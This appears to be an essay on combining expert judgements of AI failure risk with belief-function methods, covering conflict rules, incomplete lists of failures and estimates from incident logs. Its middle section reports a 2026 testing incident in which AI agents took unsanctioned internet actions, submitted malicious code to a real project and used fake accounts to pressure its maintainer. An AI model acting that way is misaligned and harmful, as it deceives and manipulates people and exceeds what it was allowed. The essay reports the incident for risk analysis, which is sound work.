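Martin also suggests using disagreement to estimate reliability when there are no records to use. In the simplest form, an expert's reliability is one minus the average conflict with the other experts, and the analyst discounts each expert by this estimate before combining them. Suppose nine experts say 10% and one says 90%, all without ignorance, and the analyst uses the distance as the measure of conflict. The nine each keep 91% of their weight, and the dissenter keeps 20%. This is sensible for ten sensors that measure the same temperature, because a sensor that differs from the other nine is probably broken. But it is risky for experts on AI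 failures, because the nine may have read the same reports and the dissenter may be the only one who has seen the agent misbehave.

### Should opposed schools be combined at all?

Martin attributes conflict either to an unreliable source or to sources that are not describing the same thing, which should not be combined. Denœux mentions a similar proposal for large conflicts, to find the cause and revise the assumptions before continuing. Both suggestions leave choosing a combination rule until last, and the examples above support that order.

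Some conflicts about AI risk come from experts answering different questions. The MIT panel and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel defined "catastrophe" so differently that combining their figures would be a mistake. The two groups in the 2023 experiment are a harder case because they used the same definition.

Lohn compares such groups to witnesses who accuse different people and can't both be right, but the comparison doesn't quite fit. The concerned group gave a 75% probability to there being *no* existential catastrophe, so neither outcome would refute either group's forecast. The groups disagreed about how to weigh the arguments, though someone could accept both sides' points. According to Lohn, the concerned group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

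An analyst could therefore ask members of both groups to rate each argument separately, judging how strongly the precedent of other species supports a prediction of catastrophe and how strongly the slowness of past change counts against it. If the groups give similar weights to one argument and very different weights to the other, that result is far more useful to a policymaker than a combined figure, because it shows which argument new evidence would have to address.

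When different rules give beliefs from 0.00025 to 0.13, a single combined figure mainly reflects the analyst's choice of rule. For schools this far apart, it seems better to average within each school, whose members largely share their evidence, and report the two triplets side by side with the reasons for them. There is still a case for combining the groups, because a policymaker who receives two triplets has to make one decision and will combine them somehow, perhaps by choosing whichever is more convenient. An explicit rule at least leaves a record that others can criticise. An analyst who also wants to give a combined figure should calculate it with several rules and publish all the results.

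When a disagreement is as small as the one about the company's AI agent, the company may be able to remove the conflict before combining the experts' judgements. Expert 1 relied partly on incidents in which similar agents deleted files, and Expert 2 on a long trial of this agent. If the agents in those incidents had wider permissions than this one, the experts are describing different systems. The company could ask Expert 1 what permissions those agents had.

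## Can the possible failures of an AI system be listed in advance?

Every calculation about the company's AI agent relies on the same four possible answers: destroyed data (D), a leak (L), disobedience (S) or no serious failure (N). The company chose these answers before the experts decided how to spread their weight over them. If the list is bad, a better combination rule won't correct the result.

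Exactly one of the answers in a frame must be true, whatever happens. The answers must also be specific enough for the question, because an expert can't give weight to a distinction that the list leaves out. A company choosing between better backups and tighter email filters needs separate answers for destroyed data and leaked data, but a company deciding only whether to switch the agent off may not.

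### Failures that overlap

The 24 risks in the MIT study overlap a good deal, so they don't form a suitable frame as they stand. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes deception and self-proliferation in its definitions of both "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" and AI that pursues its own goals. An agent that leaks personal data to an attacker belongs under both "loss of privacy" and "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks". Some risks cause others. For example, "competitive dynamics" covers races that lead developers to release error-prone systems, and "lack of capability or robustness" covers the errors. Jackson and colleagues also find many overlapping entries in the AI Risk Repository, the larger MIT catalogue from which the 24 risks come.

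The overlap caused no problem in the MIT study because the panel rated each risk separately, but it would if an analyst used the 24 risks as a frame. Suppose one expert puts 0.6 on "loss of privacy", another puts 0.6 on "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks", and both leave 0.4 to ignorance. Even if both have the same kind of leak in mind, Dempster's rule treats their judgements as contradictory, with a conflict K of 0.36, and the belief in each entry falls from 0.6 to 0.375.

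The company avoided this problem by asking only about the agent's *first* serious failure. The answers therefore leave out later failures, even much worse ones. They are also harder to interpret. If the company improves its backups and accidents become rarer, a leak is more likely to come first, so the belief in L may rise even though the agent has not become more likely to leak anything.

The other repair is to ask for a yes or no on every kind of failure and treat each combination of answers as a single possibility. Three kinds of failure give 2³ = 8 combinations, from "none" to "all three", and exactly one of them will be true. The 24 MIT risks give 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations. Mass could go to any set of these combinations, and the number of such sets has about five million digits.

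No expert could work with such a frame directly, but an analyst can ask for one triplet per risk, which takes only 48 numbers, and build the large frame from those. The weight on "a leak" goes to the set of all combinations that include a leak, which leaves the other 23 risks open. Cuzzolin calls this step a *vacuous extension*. Dempster's rule then combines the 24 extended triplets, and the belief that at least one of the harms occurs is:

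Bel(at least one) = 1 − (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂) … (1 − C₂₄)

If every triplet is [0.1, 0.6, 0.3], the result is 0.92. But the formula assumes that the evidence for each risk is independent of the evidence for the others. If all 24 triplets rested on one finding about the underlying model, and all the harms would follow if that finding were sound, the belief would be 0.1. The triplets alone don't show which figure is closer to the truth, so the expert also has to say which risks share evidence.

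### A theory with overlapping answers

Dezert and Smarandache, in *Combining uncertain and paradoxical evidences for DSm hybrid models*, propose dropping the requirement that answers be mutually exclusive. In their theory, experts can put mass on "privacy loss *and* security failure" as well as on "privacy loss *or* security failure". If one expert puts 0.6 on privacy loss and the other puts 0.6 on security failure, the product, 0.36, goes to "both" instead of to conflict. The belief in each failure stays at 0.6, which seems right for two experts who don't disagree.

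Three overlapping answers produce 19 possible claims, counting the empty one, compared with 8 for three exclusive answers. An analyst can remove overlaps known to be impossible. Ruling out the overlap between two of the three answers leaves 13 claims. Ruling out every overlap leaves 8, so the usual frame is a special case of the theory.

The obvious objection is that a finer ordinary frame does the same job. Three overlapping circles have seven regions: three in one circle only, three in exactly two, and one in all three. The regions exclude one another, so they can serve as the answers in an ordinary frame. Together with the area outside the circles, which stands for "none", they are the eight combinations of yes and no. Dempster's rule on that frame also assigns the 0.36 to "both". The ordinary frame can express more, because it includes claims such as "a leak without destroyed data", which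 "and" and "or" alone cannot express.

Dezert and Smarandache address this objection in their assumptions, by applying the theory to answers so vague that no finer exclusive frame is possible. Some AI failures do seem this vague. For example, an agent that half understood an instruction and ignored it falls somewhere between disobedience and a mistake. But checking the experts' judgements requires a rule for which incidents count as disobedience, and writing that rule creates the boundary. The theory's remaining advantage is that it has only 19 possible claims, compared with the 128 sets that seven regions allow. This advantage is small because experts use only a handful of sets anyway.

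### Does the list cover everything?

Safety engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries often use *fault trees*, diagrams that break an accident down into the component failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use them on a large scale. Such methods assume that engineers can specify most of the ways a system can fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue that this does not hold for frontier AI. A general-purpose model working in an open-ended environment can fail in new ways that are hard to list, and some of its failures hide the error. This undermines the *closed world* assumption that the frame contains the true answer.

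Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, link the difficulty of listing failures to how AI models are made. Someone who designs a valve knows what it is for and can ask what happens if it sticks. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers to fit data, so they have no blueprint to check part by part. Touzet and colleagues add that published risk scenarios are not yet comprehensive, since each tends to cover one area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, don't fill the gap because they don't aim to cover every scenario.

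The contrast with older industries is probably one of degree. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, recall that the official reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study were certain its error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. They also cite the Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976 although its engineers were sure they had solved the problems that came up during construction. Dam builders, however, have a failure rate that includes causes nobody had thought of, since about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled. AI experts have no such rate for AI catastrophes.

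An incomplete list of failures makes the risk look smaller than it is. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they add up the risks from a few chosen scenarios. A lower bound can still help a company compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. Jackson and colleagues know of no objective criterion for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Even in cybersecurity, which has well-established taxonomies, coverage is partial.

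Leaving a possible failure off the list does more harm to plausibility than to belief. Belief is a conservative figure anyway, and the omission only makes the belief in "some serious failure" more conservative. Plausibility is supposed to show how bad things could be. Expert 2 gave "some serious failure" a plausibility of only 0.5, because a long trial without trouble supported N to the degree 0.5. If the expert had in mind only accidents, leaks and disobedience, the trial may be weak evidence about other kinds of failure, in which case the plausibility should have been higher.

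A more systematic search can produce a better list. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect, rather than starting from familiar scenarios. For each, they ask how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. This is likely to find failures that brainstorming would miss, but it can't prove that none are left.

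### An incident that fits several entries, or none

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

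Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in all. The other run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

At least five entries on the MIT list fit this conduct in part:

| Entry on the MIT list | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapon development, and mass harm | Malicious code aimed at real software | Nobody was using the agent to attack the project |
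| Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Fake identities and pressure on a real person | Nobody was seeking a personal advantage |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Deception that the testers didn't want | The agent was pursuing the task AISI had set |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Deception, persuasion and cyber-offence | A capability is not yet an incident |
| Multi-agent risks | One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used | This was only part of what happened |

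So the list covers the incident only because its entries are broad enough to cover almost anything. AISI's staff, who test models professionally and had run earlier exercises with open internet access, write that they had not anticipated the extent and severity of the behaviour. They had anticipated something of the kind in theory, since researchers have discussed goal-directed deception for years. But a broad heading such as "dangerous capabilities" would not have led them to watch for fake accounts on a software platform. A list specific enough to do that would have been much more likely to leave something out.

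The company's four answers do worse. The agent destroyed no data by mistake and leaked nothing on an attacker's orders. It did not clearly disobey either, because AISI had not told it to avoid deceiving people or to keep its actions off the open internet. Yet it would be odd to describe what happened as "no serious failure". If something like this happened at the company, none of the four answers would be true. Even an expert who had expressed total ignorance by putting all the mass on the whole frame would have excluded this outcome, because the frame contains only the four listed answers.

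The company might argue that the incident counts as disobedience, since the agent must have known that nobody wanted this. That is hard to settle even with the records of what the model wrote. AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October to examine why Mythos 5 acted as it did. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated replications of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Some readers will see this as a mistake and others as knowing misconduct, so "knowingly" is not a usable criterion in the definition of S.

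AISI warns that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often agents will do this in ordinary use, but one occurrence is enough to show that a list of possible failures is incomplete if it leaves this behaviour out.

### Splitting and merging answers

Suppose the company started with two answers, "serious failure" and "no serious failure", and later wants to know which failure to expect. It can *refine* the frame by splitting "serious failure" into D, L and S. Cuzzolin gives three conditions for a proper refinement: every old answer becomes at least one new answer, no new answer comes from two old ones, and every new answer comes from an old one. Any mass on an old answer moves to the set of new answers that replaced it.

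Expert 2's triplet [0.2, 0.5, 0.3] then becomes 0.2 on {D, L, S}, 0.5 on {N} and 0.3 on the whole frame. The belief in a serious failure is still 0.2 and its plausibility 0.5. Each particular failure has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5, because the triplet doesn't distinguish between them.

*Coarsening* goes in the other direction, from fine answers to coarse ones. The mass on each set of fine answers moves to the set of all coarse answers that overlap with it. Expert 1's masses on {D} and {D, L} both move to "serious failure", and the mass on the whole frame stays there, which gives the triplet [0.6, 0, 0.4]. Belief and plausibility stay the same for every claim that both frames can express.

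Equal odds don't survive such changes. An expert without evidence who used equal odds went from 50% to 75% when the company listed three kinds of failure separately, and longer lists push the figure higher still:

| List of answers | Probability of some failure, with equal odds | Belief and plausibility, with no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure or no failure | 50% | 0 and 1 |
| Three kinds of failure, or none | 75% | 0 and 1 |
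| The 24 MIT risks, or none | 96% | 0 and 1 |
| Every combination of the 24 risks | 99.999994% | 0 and 1 |

When nobody agrees on how to list the failures, one of the best arguments for belief functions is that the degrees of belief need not depend on which list is used. The dependence returns if an analyst later converts the masses into a single probability by splitting each mass equally among the failures it covers.

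Merging answers before combining the experts' masses can also change the result, as it did when the two experts' combined belief under Dempster's rule rose from 0.45 to 0.54. The analyst should therefore combine on the finer frame and merge afterwards. Splitting an answer after the experts have given their masses does not change the result, even if the analyst splits it before combining them.

### People's numbers depend on the list

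In the mathematics, an expert's masses stay fixed when the list of possible failures changes, but real experts see the list first, and it influences the numbers they give.

The classic experiment is in *Fault trees*, a 1978 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. They asked three groups of college students to estimate, out of every 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, how many were due to each cause. One group saw a diagram with six causes plus a category called "all other problems". The other two groups each saw only three of the six causes, plus the same category. The researchers told all three groups that the causes shown probably didn't cover every possibility.

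Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of the delays to "other". Another group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Based on the full-diagram group's answers, these students should have attributed 46.8% of the delays to "other". Slovic and colleagues report that the share only doubled. The three causes still listed should have received about 53% of the delays, but received about 84%.

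In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged the overall chance of a starting failure to be lower. Professional mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, did find that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, but they still didn't adjust fully for what the researchers had left out.

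The 1978 paper also found that presenting one cause as two separate branches made it seem more important. If the company split leaks into "leaks by email" and "leaks through shared folders" in its list of AI failures, its experts would probably think leaks were more likely, even without new evidence.

Fox and Clemen (2005) offer an explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They found that judged probabilities lean systematically towards equal odds for the events the question lists. They suspect that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Even a change of wording can have this effect. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, discusses a question about next week's weather. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?"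 suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2, while "Which day will be hottest?" suggests seven and a starting point of 1/7. In the original study, answers leaned towards 1/2 with the first wording and 1/7 with the second.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* turns this into a simple model, in which a judgement mixes the person's real support for an event with a prior belief in equal odds. With n listed events and a weight w on equal odds, the judged probability of one event is:

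judged probability = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × support

Suppose an expert's real support for a serious failure is 10% and w is 0.3 (both numbers are invented). If the options are "failure" and "no failure", the expert gives failure 22%. If the options are three kinds of failure and "none", the expert's figures for the failures add up to 29.5%. With the 24 MIT risks and "none", the figures for the risks add up to 35.8%.

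If the model is right, an analyst can detect the effect by asking three separate yes-or-no questions about the first failure: whether it will be destroyed data, whether it will be a leak, and whether it will be one or the other. Each answer contains the same w/2, so adding the first two answers and subtracting the third leaves exactly w/2. With a perfectly consistent expert, the result would be 0.

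It is unclear how far these findings apply to belief functions. An expert with little evidence can leave most of the mass on the whole frame, which removes the need to start from equal odds, but none of these experiments offered people that option. Curley's students, who had it, worked with a fixed list of seven suspects, so the murder case doesn't show whether a longer list would have changed their masses. An inexpensive test would give half of a panel a short list of failures and the other half a long one, then compare the two groups' beliefs in "some serious failure".

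### A frame with only two answers

Lohn's confidence triplets avoid most of these difficulties by using the frame {catastrophe, no catastrophe}. The two answers exclude each other and cover every case as a matter of logic. A catastrophe from an unimagined cause still counts as one, so the frame doesn't require a complete list of causes.

The meaning of the experts' judgements then depends on how "catastrophe" is defined. In the MIT panel's definition, the death toll of one million is reasonably clear, but people could argue for decades about whether democratic norms had collapsed, and in which year. Defining an *AI* catastrophe also requires a rule for how far AI must have caused it. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is already difficult to tell how far AI systems, rather than people, are responsible for a recorded incident. Without clear rules on both points, two experts could give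 the same triplet while judging different events.

Missing causes can also distort the expert's own reasoning. To judge how strong the evidence against catastrophe is, an expert is likely to consider the ways one could happen and ask whether each seems blocked. An expert who thinks of five ways and finds them all unlikely may put a lot of weight on "no catastrophe", even if they missed a sixth that is more dangerous. The people who saw the shortened diagrams made a similar mistake when they judged a starting failure less likely overall. An interviewer can reduce the risk by asking what the weight on "no catastrophe" is based on. Evidence that particular routes are blocked should leave more weight on ignorance than evidence against catastrophe from any cause, such as a reason to think society would stop the damage in time.

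A two-answer frame also gives no information about causes. A triplet of [0.2, 0.5, 0.3] may be enough for a government deciding whether to spend more on AI safety in general, but it doesn't help a company choose between backups and email filters. For a single AI agent, it seems better to use a small frame of combinations, with perhaps three or four kinds of failure, and then calculate the two-answer triplet from it.

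## What can be done about a failure that nobody listed?

Suppose the company's AI agent sets up fake accounts to press a supplier for a refund. Like the conduct in AISI's exercise, this fits none of the four answers, which are destroyed data (D), a leak (L), disobedience (S) and no serious failure (N). All the mass the two experts assigned, including the mass on the whole frame, is then on false answers.

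Asking more experts would not reveal the mistake. Dempster's rule can narrow the experts' sets but never add an answer to them. Averaging and most of the rules for redistributing conflict also keep all the mass on the same four answers. If the extra experts agree with the first two, the false answers look more certain.

### A catch-all answer

The simplest remedy is to add a fifth answer, O, for any other serious failure. The mass each expert left on the whole frame now covers O as well. The plausibility of O is 0.4 for Expert 1, 0.3 for Expert 2 and 0.21 when Dempster's rule combines their judgements. The belief in O is 0 in all three cases.

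These figures assume that Expert 2's long trial without trouble counts against failures of every kind. If the people running it checked only for lost files, leaks and ignored instructions, the 0.5 on N belongs on {N, O}. Moving it there raises the combined plausibility of O to 0.55 and the plausibility of "some serious failure" from 0.66 to 1. The company therefore has to add a line to the questionnaire and also ask which failures each expert's evidence could have detected.

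A large panel can also push the plausibility of the catch-all, O, close to zero. If ten experts each give 0.7 to destroyed data and 0.3 to the whole frame, Dempster's rule leaves O with a plausibility of 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. That would be reasonable if each expert had separate evidence for destroyed data over every alternative, but an expert who has never thought of fake accounts has probably not weighed the evidence against them.

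Raising the *belief* in O above 0 is harder. A report of an agent that opened fake accounts supports a failure that people can describe, so that failure should be listed separately. Direct support for O has to come from evidence about lists, such as how often earlier ones missed a failure that later occurred.

Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, calls a catch-all an "easy but illusory solution" because it lets people put disturbing clues there instead of explaining them. This is a good objection to adding the catch-all, O, and doing nothing more, but omitting O is worse because it rules out any unlisted failure.

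### Mass on the empty set

Smets's rule leaves conflicting mass on the empty set, which appears to reveal a missing answer without anyone having to look for one. Smets (2013) gives two interpretations of this mass in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*.

In one account, mass on the empty set measures contradiction. Suppose the company makes all its files read-only, so that the agent can no longer destroy data. Expert 1's 0.3 on D now supports something impossible, and Smets moves it to the empty set. The 0.3 on {D, L} moves to L, and the 0.4 on the whole frame moves to {L, S, N}. The plausibility of a leak stays at 0.7, whereas rescaling the remaining masses would raise it to 1. Smets objects to the rescaling because he defines plausibility as the most support a claim could receive, and new information should not increase that maximum. He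 concedes that the argument depends on this definition.

The other account concerns people's limited understanding. Someone who lists the possibilities they can think of implicitly assumes that the truth is among them. Mass on the empty set then corresponds to the belief they would have given to the possibilities they left out. But Smets also writes that people can't express beliefs about possibilities they haven't conceived, and in his conclusion he again interprets the mass as contradiction.

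The second account would fit if every mass implicitly included "or something not on the list". When Expert 1 points to "destroyed data or something unlisted" and Expert 2 to "no failure or something unlisted", the only outcome both allow is an unlisted one, so the whole 0.42 of conflict between them would be belief in an unlisted outcome. But neither expert offered evidence for one. Expert 1 had read about deleted files and Expert 2 had watched an uneventful trial, so they disagreed about outcomes on the list.

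Auto-conflict, which arises even when experts agree, can produce the same number. In an example from Klopotek, two independent experts both give 0.7 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation. Smets's rule lowers these beliefs to 0.49 and 0.09 and, by coincidence, also leaves 0.42 on the empty set. Klopotek is dismayed that agreement weakens both beliefs, so he limits himself to closed-world theories.

The warning can also fail to appear. If both experts give 0.6 to destroyed data and 0.4 to the whole frame, the empty set receives nothing, even if the agent is about to open fake accounts. A panel whose members have all read the same reports is especially likely to miss a failure this way.

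*Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) rejects the open-world reading. It treats mass on the empty set as a sign that some expert observations were inconsistent, and rescales the rest so that belief in the consistent observations isn't reduced. It also says that under an open world an expert can never be wrong, because any contradiction can be attributed to something unlisted. *An Interpretation of Belief Functions by means of a Probabilistic Multi-modal Logic* (Dambreville, 2018) points out that the open-world assumption has no counterpart in the usual forms of probability, so it is unclear what an analyst could compare the 0.42 with to see whether it was too high.

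It may be more useful to examine each piece of conflict separately, since Martin suggests that the pieces could stand for several unknown answers instead of one. The 0.30 of conflict between failure and no failure gives little reason to suspect a new kind of failure. The 0.12 between an accident or a leak and disobedience might be worth discussing with the experts, because both could have the same ambiguous conduct in mind. Any new answer would have to come from that discussion, because the 0.12 doesn't identify one.

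### Assigning mass outside the list directly

Deng (2014), in *Generalized Evidence Theory*, argues that anyone who believes the world is open shouldn't have to wait for a conflict before saying so. His theory lets each expert put mass on the empty set from the start, and the empty set now means anything outside the frame instead of a contradiction. Deng gives the example of an air force that knows three types of enemy jet while the enemy is secretly developing a fourth. One radar may report the new jet as type A and another as type C. Similarly, doctors' list of the causes of pneumonia was incomplete before SARS appeared.

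If Expert 1 put 0.1 on the empty set, the judgement would presumably be that a tenth of the evidence points to something unlisted. This is hard to distinguish from putting 0.1 on O, and it needs the same kind of support. The difference lies in how Deng combines the masses:

m(∅) = m₁(∅) × m₂(∅)

m(A) = (1 − m(∅)) × Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), where the sum runs over all B and C with B ∩ C = A.

Here K includes every product that involves the empty set. If K is 1, all the mass goes to the empty set.

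In one of Deng's examples, two sources put 0.6 and 0.7 on the empty set, and the combined mass is 0.42. Two sources that each indicate the list is probably incomplete therefore give a weaker warning together than either gives alone. If they had put the same masses on an ordinary "other" answer, Dempster's rule would have given it 0.875.

Ignorance causes a worse problem. Suppose one expert gives 0.4 to destroyed data and 0.6 to the empty set, while another knows nothing and puts everything on the whole frame. The second expert's mass on the empty set is 0, so the product of the two masses is 0 and the first expert's warning of an unlisted failure is lost. The formula then rescales the 0.4 on destroyed data to 1. If the frame included an ordinary "other" answer instead, the second expert's mass would cover it too, and the first expert's judgement would stay as it was.

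Deng's rule also jumps between extremes. In Zadeh's two-doctor example, neither doctor puts any mass on the empty set, so the rule reduces to Dempster's and makes a brain tumour certain. If each doctor had moved the 0.01 for a tumour to their preferred diagnosis, K would be 1 and the rule would make it certain that the disease was *not* on the list. For a panel on AI failures, "other" is easier to explain and gives more sensible results.

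### Experts with different lists

One expert's unlisted failure may be on another expert's list. Suppose one expert has studied agents that handle files and considers only two outcomes, destroyed data and no failure. Another has studied deception and considers only fake accounts and no failure. Each puts 0.9 on the failure they know about and 0.1 on no failure. No failure is the only outcome on both lists, so Dempster's rule gives it a belief of 1, even though each expert was 90% confident that there would be a failure.

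*FNBT* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves that further evidence cannot correct this kind of mistake. Its remedy, the *full negation belief transformation*, reinterprets support for one answer as a denial of the others the expert considered. It works in four steps.

1. Check whether either expert supports an answer that shares nothing with any set the other supports. Here both D and F meet this condition.
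2. Merge the lists, which gives {D, F, N}.
3. Rewrite each mass as a denial. The first expert's 0.9 on D becomes "not N", or {D, F}, and the 0.1 on N becomes "not D", or {F, N}. The second expert's 0.9 also becomes {D, F}, and the 0.1 becomes "not F", or {D, N}.
4. Combine the new masses with Dempster's rule.

The result is 0.81 on {D, F}, 0.09 on D, 0.09 on F and 0.01 on N. The belief in some failure is 0.99, of which 0.81 doesn't favour either kind. He et al. obtain the same four numbers for a version of Zadeh's example that replaces certainty of a tumour with a belief of 0.01.

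They tested the method on classifiers for three datasets of irises, wheat seeds and wines, each with three classes. One classifier learned from examples of the first two classes and the other from examples of the last two. The table shows how often the combined output was correct:

| Method | Iris | Seeds | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full negation, choosing the most plausible class | 93% | 83% | 86% |
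| Best competing method | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Dempster's rule | 33% | 33% | 39% |
| Smets's rule | 33% | 21% | 28% |

On the iris data, Dempster's rule assigned every flower to the one species that both classifiers knew. *A new approach for generation of generalized basic probability assignment* (2020) presents a modified version of Deng's rule as a repair of the original. The modified version scored the same as Dempster's rule on all three datasets.

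The improvement is large, but each class was on at least one classifier's list. The method could not have identified a flower of a fourth species, just as in the AI example it could not identify a failure that neither expert had considered.

The method also treats an answer that an expert has ruled out the same as one the expert never considered. In Zadeh's example, the first doctor gives concussion a mass of 0, which the method turns into a plausibility of 1. If the doctor had given it 0.001, its plausibility would have stayed at 0.001, so judging concussion slightly less likely makes it far more plausible.

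He and colleagues designed the method for companies that can't share data or retrain one another's models. Human experts can read a merged list and say whether their evidence bears on the new entries, which is better than estimating this with a formula.

### Changing the list after a surprise

Once the agent has opened fake accounts, the company can add that failure, F, to the frame and ask what next year's first serious failure will be. It then has to reassign the experts' old masses. The mass on the whole old frame moves to the whole new frame, because an expert with no evidence about the old answers usually has none about F either. For each of the other masses, the company has to determine whether the evidence counted against F or came from an expert who had not thought of F.

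Expert 1's 0.3 on D came from incidents in which agents deleted files, so it can stay on D. The 0.3 on {D, L} came from loose permissions, which also make it easier to open accounts, so it should move to {D, L, F}. Expert 2's 0.2 on S came from ignored instructions and can stay there. If the trial did not monitor the agent's dealings with outsiders, the 0.5 on N should move to {N, F}.

This choice makes a great difference to the combined result under Dempster's rule, even before anyone counts the new incident as evidence:

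| How the company carries over the old masses | Belief in F | Plausibility of F |
|---|---|---|
| It adds F only to the whole frame | 0 | 0.21 |
| It decides piece by piece, as above | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| It adds F to every set | 0.42 | 1 |

The last row turns the whole conflict into belief in fake accounts, which is Smets's second interpretation of the empty set with the unlisted failure now named. The belief of 0.21 in the middle row is reasonable because fake accounts are the only outcome that fits both pieces of evidence. Loose permissions point to destroyed data, a leak or fake accounts, while the quiet trial points to no failure or to something it did not monitor. To make such decisions, the company needs a record of the evidence behind each mass as well as the masses themselves.

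Fioretti makes this kind of revision central to the theory. He distinguishes "known unknowns", known possibilities with unknown probabilities, from "unknown unknowns", possibilities nobody has thought of. In his account, mass on the empty set represents the fear that something else may happen. When this mass passes a threshold, people start looking for new hypotheses. Sherlock Holmes has a lower threshold than Dr Watson, and the mass falls to zero by the end of a detective story.

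Fioretti quotes a passage from Shafer's 1976 book that describes two opposing pressures on anyone constructing a frame. A tighter frame, with more assumptions, helps evidence combine into interesting conclusions, while a looser one helps avoid too much internal conflict. Zadeh's patient could loosen the frame by asking whether someone can have both meningitis and a concussion, in which case the missing answer would be a combination of listed ones. A company whose experts disagree sharply could ask whether an agent might both delete files and deceive people.

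This is a plausible description of how investigators work, but the company can calculate little from it. Fioretti reports that estimates of the threshold exist only for particular experiments, and he acknowledges that mass on the empty set still needs careful mathematical foundations. He also measures unknown unknowns by conflict, so his account has the same false alarms and missed warnings as Smets's rule.

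### Estimating the unlisted from a log

A log of past incidents can suggest how much weight an unlisted failure deserves. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind at:

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

Suppose that companies using similar agents have pooled a log of 40 serious incidents. (The log is invented.)

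| Kind of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Destroyed data | 18 |
| Leak | 11 |
| Disobedience | 5 |
| Confidential message sent to the wrong customer | 2 |
| Fake accounts | 1 |
| Unauthorised purchase | 1 |
| Disabled alarm | 1 |
| Forged approval | 1 |

Four kinds appear only once, so the estimate is 4/40, or 10%. This makes sense because, if each incident is removed in turn, 36 of them are of a kind that still appears among the other 39. Each of the other four would have surprised someone who had a log of only the remaining 39. The estimate is rough when the log is short. With five such kinds instead of four, it would be 12.5%.

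The 10% applies only if a serious incident occurs. It gives the triplet [0.1, 0.9, 0] for the claim "the next serious incident will be of a new kind". An analyst who considers the log only 50% reliable as a guide would discount this to [0.05, 0.45, 0.5]. "Other" then has a belief above 0 for a reason that people can inspect and dispute. None of the other methods provides such a reason.

The calculation assumes that incidents are independent draws from a stable process. A new model or wider permissions change the process, and new kinds of failure may become more common even when the estimate from the old log is low. Incidents can also share a cause. If 12 of the 18 deletions came from a single faulty update, counting those 12 as one incident would leave 29 incidents in the log and raise the estimate to 14%.

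Selective reporting can bias the result in either direction. Strange incidents attract attention, so a log compiled from news reports may contain too many kinds of failure that were seen only once. But people don't monitor for failures they haven't thought of, and an agent that deceives people may hide what it did, so the log may also contain too few.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts the incidents. Merging the four single incidents into "unauthorised action" leaves no kind seen once and reduces the estimate to 0. Splitting the 11 leaks by route might produce three more kinds seen once, which would raise it to 17.5%. It is reasonable to treat two incidents as the same kind if the same safeguard would have stopped both, and to settle on this rule before counting.

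Published attempts to apply the estimate to AI incidents are hard to find, and existing records would not suit it well. In AISI's exercise, for example, one model accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, so those runs provide little evidence about what a different model would do. There is no log of catastrophes to count. Even for everyday failures, the estimate measures how often new kinds occur, not how much damage they do.

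A company with a usable log could set the weight on "other" from the number of unlisted failures in the log, and a company without one could at least keep "other" on the list and leave its plausibility high. Either step would record that knowledge is missing, but neither would lead anyone to watch for fake accounts. Someone first has to describe that failure, using another expert's list, an odd log entry or a more systematic search, and then the company has to revise the frame.

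## How does a belief interval lead to a decision?

A company with a single probability of failure can multiply it by the loss and compare the result with the cost of prevention. With a belief and a plausibility, the company gets two expected losses, and the cost of prevention may lie between them.

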